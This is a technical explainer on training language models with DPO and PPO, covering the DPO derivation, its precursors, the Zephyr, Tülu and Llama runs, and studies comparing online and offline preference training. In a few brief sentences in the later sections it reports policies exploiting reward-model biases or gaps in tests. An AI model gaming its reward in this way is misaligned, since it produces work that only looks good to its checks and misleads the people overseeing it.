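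DPO depends on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 and the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which was already in the 2019 GPT-2 paper. Neither deriving these nor training a model with DPO requires running PPO, so in principle someone could have developed DPO in 2019.

The work on PPO made DPO easier to motivate and test. It established the KL-penalised reward as the usual objective and gave later researchers a strong method to compare against. Stiennon and colleagues released their 64,832 summary comparisons, and Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness data. A team with no interest in reinforcement learning could have collected such comparisons too, but by 2023 researchers could use these public datasets instead.

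## How DPO removed the reward model and the sampling loop

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many groups outside the large labs soon wanted to train their own assistants. InstructGPT's recipe was public, but its PPO stage was hard to copy because it needed four networks and a wrong hyperparameter setting could ruin a training run.

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) report using twelve machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO at NVIDIA. The four networks ran as separate modules that exchanged data over a network. They warn that unsuitable settings can make the policy collapse, and list the random seed, KL penalty, learning rate and batch size among those that are hard to tune.

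Their alternative used the reward model once, to score about 100,000 existing responses. They put each score in the prompt and fine-tuned the language model to write the response that had received it. After training, they put a score of 5 in the prompt to get a good response. This took four machines and about 9% of the computing resources PPO needed, and people ranked the results about the same as PPO's on 160 prompts. The method still needed a reward model, as did most of the alternatives other groups had published earlier that year.

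### Ways round PPO in early 2023

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) turned the labels into text in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*. They fine-tuned a model on sequences that contained a question, a worse answer marked "Bad" and a better answer marked "Good". To request a better answer, a user then puts "Good" in the prompt. When people compared summaries, they preferred this model's 45% of the time and a PPO policy's 31% of the time, and the rest were ties.

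In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the instruction to fit the answer. Their model answered reasoning questions, a script checked the answers, and the software replaced each instruction with one the answer satisfied, so even a wrong answer could serve as a training example. They call this hindsight instruction relabelling, and it beat PPO by 11% on 12 reasoning tasks.

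In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained the policy to rank responses. Before training, they collected several responses to each prompt, from the model itself or other sources, and ranked them with a reward model or human labels. The loss scored each response by the policy's average log-probability per token and penalised every pair that these scores put in the wrong order. A second loss term trained the policy to imitate the best response. When human judges compared RRHF with PPO on helpful and harmless dialogue, RRHF had 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses.

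*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the best-of-n sampling described earlier. It samples several responses to each prompt, fine-tunes the policy on the one with the highest reward-model score, and repeats the process with the improved policy. Only one network has to be in memory at a time. It samples new responses because theory suggests that a fixed dataset must cover whatever the best policy might write, which is impractical with so many possible responses.

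Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, came closest to DPO. Their loss for a pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term pushes the preferred response's log-probability above the other's until it leads by a margin δ, set to 1. The term is 0.6 when the lead is 0.4, and zero when the lead is 1 or more. The second term trains the policy to imitate a reference summary, which keeps it near its supervised starting point without a frozen copy of that starting model in memory.

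SLiC-HF has two versions. The direct version trains on people's existing comparisons. The sample-and-rank version draws new responses from the SFT model and orders them with a reward or ranking model. The direct version's summaries kept getting longer during training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to responses in the data that other models had written. They used the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint, so even this version relied partly on a learned model. The ranking model scored the direct version's summaries above the references 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the best sample-and-rank model.

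In human evaluation, a 770-million-parameter sample-and-rank policy beat the 6-billion-parameter PPO policy of Stiennon and colleagues by 66% to 34%. Its summaries were longer, however, and the two policies did about equally well when their summaries were the same length. Zhao and colleagues considered PPO too difficult to reimplement correctly, so they compared against summaries that Stiennon's team had already published.

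| Method | Reward or ranking model | New responses from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Hindsight | No | No |
| Hindsight instruction relabelling | No, but a script checks answers | Every round |
| RRHF | Yes, unless people rank the responses | Usually, before training |
| RAFT | Yes | Every round |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | Yes | Before training, from the SFT model |
| SLiC-HF, direct | Only to choose a checkpoint | No |

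When DPO appeared in May 2023, researchers had already trained on fixed human comparisons without using a reward model in the loss or generating new samples. But they had designed those losses separately from the objective that PPO maximises. DPO's loss is derived from that objective, so its β has the same meaning as PPO's.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Normally the reward is known and the policy is the unknown. DPO solves for the reward instead, using the rearranged formula from the section on the KL penalty:

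$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x), but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and the two terms cancel. The probability that people prefer the first response is therefore

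$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step replaces π\* with the policy being trained. For this policy, β times a response's log-ratio is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

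If $\hat r_w$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response and $\hat r_l$ that of the other one, the loss, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, is

$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. No reinforcement learning stage follows because the policy that fits the preferences is already the best policy for its own implicit reward.

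Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for the best policy to earlier papers, the oldest from 2007. Their new step was to substitute the reward from that formula into the preference model, where Z(x) cancels. The cancellation requires comparisons between responses to the same prompt. With a separate rating for each response, Z(x) would remain in the loss.

The three-response example from the section on the KL penalty provides a check. The table uses the best policy at β = 1.

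| Response | Reward | Log-ratio | Log-ratio plus log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1.03 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | −0.03 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 0.97 | 2 |

The third log-ratio minus the first is 0.97 − (−1.03) = 2, which is the true gap between their rewards. Each log-ratio is 1.03 lower than its reward because log Z = log 2.793 = 1.03. This offset doesn't affect preferences, which depend only on the gaps between rewards.

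Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Among reward functions that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form of β times a log-ratio. A reward written in this form can therefore represent any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model could.

### What one training step does

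For each pair, DPO sums the log-probabilities of each response's tokens under the policy and under the reference policy. The loss uses only these four sums. The responses already exist, so the networks can process all their tokens in parallel. The reference policy's sums never change, so a program can compute them once in advance and then remove that network from memory.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are 2 for the preferred response and −1 for the other. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3 and the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy, every margin is zero and every loss is 0.693.

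The gradient of the loss shows how the policy will change:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{loss} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. In the example, the weight on this update is σ(−0.3) = 0.426. If the log-ratios were swapped, the margin would be −0.3, the weight 0.574 and the loss 0.854. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order therefore have more influence, as in reward-model training.

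The reference policy affects the gradient only through this weight, because its probabilities are fixed. As the margin on a pair grows, the weight falls towards zero and the pair stops changing the policy. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the other without the weight. On Reddit summarization, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when".

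(Anyone checking the gradient should use the version in the main text of the DPO paper. The derivation in its appendix swaps the two responses, which gives the largest weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.)

A small β lets the policy move far from the reference policy in DPO, as it does in PPO. In the example, the policy's odds of writing the preferred response rather than the other are e³, or about 20, times the reference policy's. At β = 0.1, this implies only a 57% chance that people prefer that response.

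The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −4 and −7 give the same margin of 0.3 as 2 and −1, although at −4 the preferred response has less than 2% of its original probability. The loss can therefore fall while the policy becomes less likely to write the preferred responses. Other responses gain the lost probability, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

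### When DPO and PPO lead to the same policy

The derivation shows that DPO and PPO have the same best policy under ideal conditions: labellers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the data cover enough responses, the network is flexible enough, and both methods are trained to convergence.

Both methods normally rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so cycles in people's preferences and differences in taste are a problem for either. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) points out that treating all annotators' preferences as the same often favours the majority. Unanimous preferences can also cause a problem. If everyone prefers A to B, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is infinite. A reward model trained for one pass over the data stops at a finite gap, which PPO then weighs against the KL penalty. DPO has no such second stage, so the longer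 it trains on that pair, the less likely B becomes relative to A, whatever the value of β.

Missing comparisons affect the two methods differently. Suppose labellers in the three-response example compare only the first two responses, and their choices reflect the true reward gap of 1. The reference probabilities of these two responses are 0.5 and 0.3, so at β = 1 the DPO loss is lowest when the policy writes the second response 1.63 times as often as the first. The table shows two policies that satisfy this condition.

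| | First response | Second response | Third response | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Policy B | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.90 | 1.16 |

The two policies have the same DPO loss, although policy B nearly always writes the third response and the other never does. In a real network, the outcome depends on how training on some responses changes the probabilities of others. PPO would sample the third response from policy B, score it with the reward model, and apply the KL penalty for writing it so often. The score could still be wrong, because the reward model has never seen such a response either.

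The proof by Rafailov and colleagues also requires the reference policy to give every response a probability above zero. A language model does this in theory, but if good answers are very rare under the reference policy, they are unlikely to appear in pairs it generated. If another model generated the pairs, they may not cover the responses the reference policy tends to give. When the model that wrote the responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference policy, which reduces the mismatch.

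The formula for π\* assumes the policy can give any probability to any response. Real networks share their weights across prompts, so improving one answer can make another worse. PPO's objective equals a constant minus β times KL(π‖π\*). This KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so errors on text the policy often writes count most, whereas in DPO errors on the pairs in the dataset count most. If the network can't match π\* everywhere, the two methods may produce different policies.

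The equivalence also applies only to fully trained policies. In practice, PPO stops after a set number of episodes and DPO after a few passes over the preference pairs. Two unfinished runs with the same β can be at very different distances from the reference policy, so matching β doesn't ensure a fair comparison.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters on film reviews, summaries and dialogue.

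The film-review task was the most controlled. GPT-2 Large had to continue the first few words of a review so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier replaced human labellers and compared every pair among four continuations of each of 25,000 openings, producing 150,000 pairs. Because the classifier's score was the true reward, the team could plot reward against KL divergence for 22 runs of different methods.

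DPO achieved the highest reward at every divergence, even against PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's scores while DPO had only the pairs. No policy can get more reward than the exact solution at the same divergence, so those PPO runs must have failed to find the best policy for their own reward. Better tuning or longer training might have closed the gap, as longer training largely did for Ziegler and colleagues. The result is good evidence that DPO optimises the objective well on a small task, but the task didn't involve human preferences.

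For Reddit summaries, DPO and PPO started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used labels from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both figures are for a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most likely token. At higher temperatures, PPO's results deteriorated much more than DPO's. The team barely tuned β for DPO, so its result might have been better with more tuning.

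The result of comparing the two methods directly depended on the judge. The table shows how often each judge preferred another summary to one that PPO generated at a temperature of 0.

| Judge | DPO | SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the main points better | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4, also asked to avoid unimportant details | 54% | 32% |
| People | 58% | 43% |

With the simpler question, GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO. The team used the longer question for its main results because, with the simpler one, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In the DPO comparison, people agreed with one another only 65% of the time, so a 58% preference for DPO is a modest lead. People also chose the SFT model's summaries over PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO improved only moderately on its starting point, and a stronger PPO run might have matched DPO.

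The team also tried both policies on news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO kept its lead, but GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference summaries only 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and Anthropic's 170,000 labelled dialogues. The team first fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in the dataset. It did about as well as, or better than, picking the best of 128 samples with a reward model.

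The PPO baseline for dialogue was very weak. The team took a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. They instead used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. That is reasonable because the two had looked similar in earlier summarisation work, but it leaves the paper without an informative test of DPO against PPO on dialogue.

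The experiments gave good evidence that DPO worked and was much easier to run. They did not establish whether it would also beat a carefully tuned PPO run, which later researchers tested more directly.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, two months after the DPO paper, and had trained its chat models with PPO. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the first few rounds of preference training used only rejection sampling. As in RAFT, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it. The 70-billion-parameter model generated all of these answers, and Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on them. At one point Meta trained only on samples from the previous round, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems until Meta added back the best samples from earlier rounds.

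After the fourth round, Meta added PPO on top of rejection sampling. It used a β of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, and trained for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its training took 18 to 37 hours. Splitting the weights across GPUs at first made generation about 20 times slower, so Meta gathered them on each machine before generating. Few groups had the hardware or engineers to do this.

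Three months later, a small team at Hugging Face used DPO to train a model from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral without collecting human labels (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four models' responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. DPO training used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s.

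On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 scores out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama 2 was slightly ahead, with a win rate of 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. The two models had different starting points and training data, so the comparison can't show that DPO is better than PPO. GPT-4 also supplied Zephyr's preference labels and judged both benchmarks, so Zephyr may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Tunstall and colleagues did not address safety, and Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding. They also found that DPO failed badly if they skipped supervised fine-tuning.

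In November 2023, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington applied Zephyr's settings to larger models. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) describes the result, Tülu 2, as the first stable demonstration of DPO at 70 billion parameters. Three passes over the data took about seven days on 512 TPU cores. The table shows scores before and after DPO.

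| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average of all seven tests | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

DPO greatly improved open-ended answers, as judged by GPT-4, and left general knowledge almost unchanged. Multilingual scores fell sharply at the two larger model sizes, enough to lower the largest model's overall average, although the paper's introduction says that DPO did not degrade the models' capabilities. PPO had also reduced some of InstructGPT's benchmark scores, so this kind of loss occurred both with and without reinforcement learning.

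Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3 in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also tried PPO, and that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. This is one company's experience with its own data. But a lack of expertise can't easily explain the choice, because Meta already knew how to run PPO at this scale.

Meta trained in rounds, mainly on the most recent comparisons, whose responses came from the best models of earlier rounds. Each DPO run was offline, but the pairs stayed fairly close to what the current policy would write, which reduces the coverage problem. Meta set β to 0.1 and added a loss term that imitates the preferred responses, to stop their probability from falling during training.

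Meta kept a reward model too, even though DPO had removed the need for one in preference training. Meta used it to pick the best of several sampled responses for supervised fine-tuning and to help filter that data, counting scores in the top quarter as high quality.

The Allen Institute's next models also combined the two approaches. *Tulu 3* (2024) explored both DPO and PPO for preference training and chose DPO for the released models, which have up to 405 billion parameters. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check the answers. In that last stage, the policy again learned from responses it generated during training.

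## Choosing between online PPO and offline preference training

The original DPO experiments did not settle whether a carefully tuned PPO run would do better. Between April and June 2024, three studies tested this or a similar question, and all three found that online training did better. The advantage ranged from less than one point on a benchmark average to the difference between working and meaningless code. These studies used Llama 2, Code Llama and T5 models, which are now several generations old, so their exact numbers are mainly of historical interest. More recent work investigates where the advantage comes from.

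### Three comparisons from 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) compared the two methods using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. On a reward model that neither method had used in training, the SFT model averaged 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. When GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts, PPO won 42 comparisons and DPO won 30, with 28 ties. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO's responses 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

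The gap was much larger in programming, where the reward came from test cases. The table shows the share of problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved. For each problem, it had five attempts on APPS, while on CodeContests it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
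| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO, which samples new responses between rounds of training, made the model worse. A model trained with ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset solved no problems after one epoch and produced many meaningless snippets. But PPO's advantage depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, the PPO model did slightly worse than the SFT model at every difficulty level of APPS.

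PPO also depended heavily on tuning. With batches of 64, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the SFT model's share. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy raised this to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same changes raised the average score only from 0.706 to 0.718. For DPO, Xu and colleagues searched over batch size and tried a few values of β, so they probably tuned it less than PPO.

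Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tuned both methods in pilot runs and then trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets. The table gives averages over six benchmark categories. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
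| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Replacing Chatbot Arena with UltraFeedback added 6.3 points with either method, about nine times PPO's average gain over DPO, though UltraFeedback also had three times as many pairs. Improving the data is therefore a better first use of a limited budget than changing the algorithm.

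PPO scored higher than DPO on coding across all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average, but averaged 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its average advantage of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO reduced the SFT model's safety score less than DPO did. Safety scores hardly differed on the other four datasets.

In a smaller test with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO averaged 64.9, or 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. (One sentence in the paper says DPO performed better here, but its table shows the opposite.) Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO run lowered the average to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

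Tang and colleagues trained both online and offline with the same loss, IPO, rather than PPO. IPO is a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. (The paper prints the target as β/2, but it must be 1/(2β) for a larger β to keep the policy closer to its reference, as they intended.) An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for the labellers, and most policies had 770 million parameters.

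On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The difference was large for summaries and helpful dialogue and smaller for the other two. The offline results came from a search over several settings, while the online runs used one setting that earlier work had tuned on summaries, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap narrowed slowly with larger policies but persisted up to 11 billion parameters.

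### Separating fresh responses, rewards and losses

A test of PPO against DPO changes three things at once: whether the responses are fresh or fixed, whether the reward is explicit or implicit, and the form of the loss. Other comparisons change fewer of these:

| Comparison | Responses | Source of the reward or labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | Different | Different | Different |
| Online and offline DPO | Different | Different | Same |
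| DPO with and without a reward model's soft labels | Same | Different | Nearly the same |
| Online data in its original order and shuffled | Same, in a different order | Same | Same |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a step of online DPO. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair, and the ordinary DPO loss updates the policy. Iterative DPO does the same in a few large rounds. Neither method needs a value model, so the networks for a 7-billion-parameter run take 140 GB of memory, only 14 GB more than for offline DPO.

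On Xu and colleagues' dialogue task, iterative DPO scored 0.678, closing 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. On a safety dataset, four rounds of iterative DPO raised the share of safe responses to 99.9%, matching PPO's 99.5%, but the responses remained much less helpful than PPO's. Fresh data therefore accounted for a large part, but not all, of PPO's advantage in these experiments.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared online and offline DPO in a controlled test on Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model from the same SFT checkpoint and on the same comparisons as offline DPO. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and kept the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With the same loss, settings and number of updates, online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's.

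This test still changes both the responses and the source of the labels. In another experiment, GPT-4o labelled pairs of summaries that the SFT model had written. Offline DPO on those pairs did about as well as a round of online DPO that started from the same SFT model and trained on its samples. A further round using samples from the new DPO policy improved the results again, which suggests that it matters whether the responses come from the current policy.

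Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, did the reverse, keeping the responses fixed and changing the labels. Their method, DP3O, first trains an explicit preference model on the pairs, then trains the policy to match both the original labels and that model's probabilities, such as a 70% preference for one response. Each win rate below is an average over comparisons with the starting model and with the preferred responses in the dataset.

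| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O, also offline | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O was almost five points behind iterative DPO, although the abstract describes their performance as comparable. It closed about half the gap without generating any new responses, so the explicit preference model explains a good part of the difference, and fresh responses may explain the rest. The simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, as does the explicit preference model, so this set-up may have exaggerated its benefit.

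The explicit model may do better because it is harder to overfit. Its final layer reduces each response to one score, while DPO's implicit reward adds up log-ratios for every token. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the implicit model could memorise them all, while the explicit model did no better than chance.

Iterative DPO still needs reasonably good labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, it scored 54.4%, ahead of offline DPO's 49.1% but behind DP3O's 59.6%. With 45% flipped, it fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. Each round trained the policy on pairs ranked by a bad preference model, and the next round started from the damaged policy.

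*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that online training can do worse than offline training even without deliberate label noise. Its offline DPO run rose about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO remained within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly exploiting biases in an external reward model. Both runs used the model's own responses, with a single batch for offline training and a continuous supply for online training, so the result doesn't support training on old responses from other models.

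### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

A fixed dataset may lack examples of the current policy's own mistakes, such as a habit of ending answers with an invented citation. Online training samples such answers and can make them less likely if the reward model gives them low scores.

Xu and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch on their safety data. When DPO started from a model trained on a different dataset, it produced safe responses 55.4% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the preference dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. PPO was above 99% from either starting point. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also advises against DPO when the data cover the possible answers poorly. But the survey's dialogue comparison repeats the 42–28–30 result from 2024, so it isn't independent confirmation.

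Wider coverage alone does not explain the advantage of online training. Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline policy on them. Despite having the same responses and labels, the offline policy improved little on most tasks. Mild shuffling did no harm, so the data can be slightly out of date. The importance of order also depends on the loss. When they replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair, the fully shuffled data worked as well as online training.

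Offline training on pairs of responses from the final online policy barely improved the SFT model, even though those responses were much better than the SFT model's own. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. The most useful pairs seem to include responses that the policy being trained is currently likely to produce, because a weak policy learns little about its usual errors from two excellent answers.

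### Is it easier to check than to write?

The online advantage is still puzzling because the reward model learns only from the original comparisons, and sampling new responses can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and both reach their optimum. The difference must therefore come from how real networks learn from limited data.

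Their explanation is that people's preferences may follow a fairly simple rule, even when it is hard to write a response that satisfies it. A reward model can learn the rule from relatively few comparisons. Online training then only has to search among policies that score well under that rule, while DPO has to learn to write good responses directly from the comparison pairs.

Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the data with new prompts hardly helped, so the advantage didn't come simply from giving the optimiser more examples. When summaries had only two words, which makes writing them about as easy as judging them, online training added at most about one point. It added nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular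 reference summary.

The results of the last two tests could also have other explanations. A policy that writes only two words makes few mistakes for online training to find. A reward model that isn't given the reference summary can't learn ROUGE-L well, so its scores would be a poor guide for any online method. The main experiments cover only one task and the Pythia family of models. Online training may help both because checking is easier and because the policy is trained on its own mistakes, but these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

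### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one, not on whether the preferred response becomes more likely overall. If the policy could adjust each response separately, a training step on a pair would still make the preferred response more likely. Real networks use the same weights for all responses, so a step can raise the probability of a third response more than that of either response in the pair.

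In a simple example, a policy has a single weight, w, and gives a response with n bullet points a probability proportional to $e^{wn}$, so a larger w makes responses with more bullet points more likely. The preferred response has one bullet point, the rejected response has none, and a third response, absent from the data, has three.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 1 | 0 | 3 |
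| Probability at w = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability at w = 1 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.844 |

DPO raises w because this makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. At w = 1, the ratio of their probabilities has risen from 1 to 2.7 and the loss has fallen. But the preferred response has lost two thirds of its probability, and the third response has gained nearly all of it. This is called likelihood displacement. An online run would soon sample the third response, and a low score for it would push w back down.

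Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred responses in their datasets fell during every kind of training run, and most sharply in the offline ones. This isn't always harmful, because better responses may become more likely instead. In online training, the reward model at least scores the responses that become more likely. The meaningless programs that DPO produced on CodeContests could be an extreme case of probability moving to worse responses.

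Adding a loss that imitates the preferred response, as Meta did for Llama 3, directly counteracts the fall in that response's probability. Training on pairs from the current policy also reduces the risk, because responses that gain probability are then more likely to appear in the next batch. Logging the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately helps detect displacement.

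### Unequal compute and biased judges

The comparisons between PPO and DPO didn't give both methods the same resources. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, PPO took three days, after ten hours of reward-model training, while DPO took nine hours. If the hardware was the same, PPO used about nine times as much machine time for a gain of 1.2 points. A team could put the difference toward better preference data, which had a larger effect. Tang and colleagues measured budget by KL divergence, so their results don't establish which method is better for a given amount of compute.

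Using models as judges makes the results less certain. In the dialogue tests of Xu and colleagues, GPT-4's judgements matched people's only about 60% of the time, although both favoured PPO overall. When Ivison and colleagues extended a PPO run to three epochs, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but its score on GSM8k (school mathematics problems) peaked after one epoch and its ability to follow checkable instructions after half an epoch. As with Zephyr, GPT-4 had both labelled the training preferences and judged AlpacaEval.

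### Online training without a value model

None of these comparisons included RLOO or GRPO, which replace the value model with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. That PPO outperformed DPO therefore isn't evidence that the value model helped. Ivison and colleagues expected their findings to apply to simpler policy-gradient methods, but they didn't test this.

Removing the value model saves nearly half of PPO's memory, as it does in online DPO. If a program supplies the reward, the reward model is also unnecessary. Training time falls much less, because generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time in the 13-billion-parameter experiments, and group methods still generate several responses to each prompt.

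A value model can also make it harder to speed up generation. When Ivison and colleagues generated responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, the value model's predictions became out of date and training became unstable. Recomputing the predictions before each update fixed this. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the benchmark average fell from 61.7 to 61.1. RLOO and GRPO avoid this problem because they have no value model, although out-of-date responses can still cause them other problems.

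Tasks with checkable answers suit these simpler methods well. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward depends on the answer. The paper uses RLOO to compute the advantages. A program can check millions of fresh responses, which avoids two of the main drawbacks of online training. No human preference labels are needed, and the policy has no learned reward model to exploit, though it may still find gaps in the tests. Swamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as reasoning models trained this way, on responses from the current policy.

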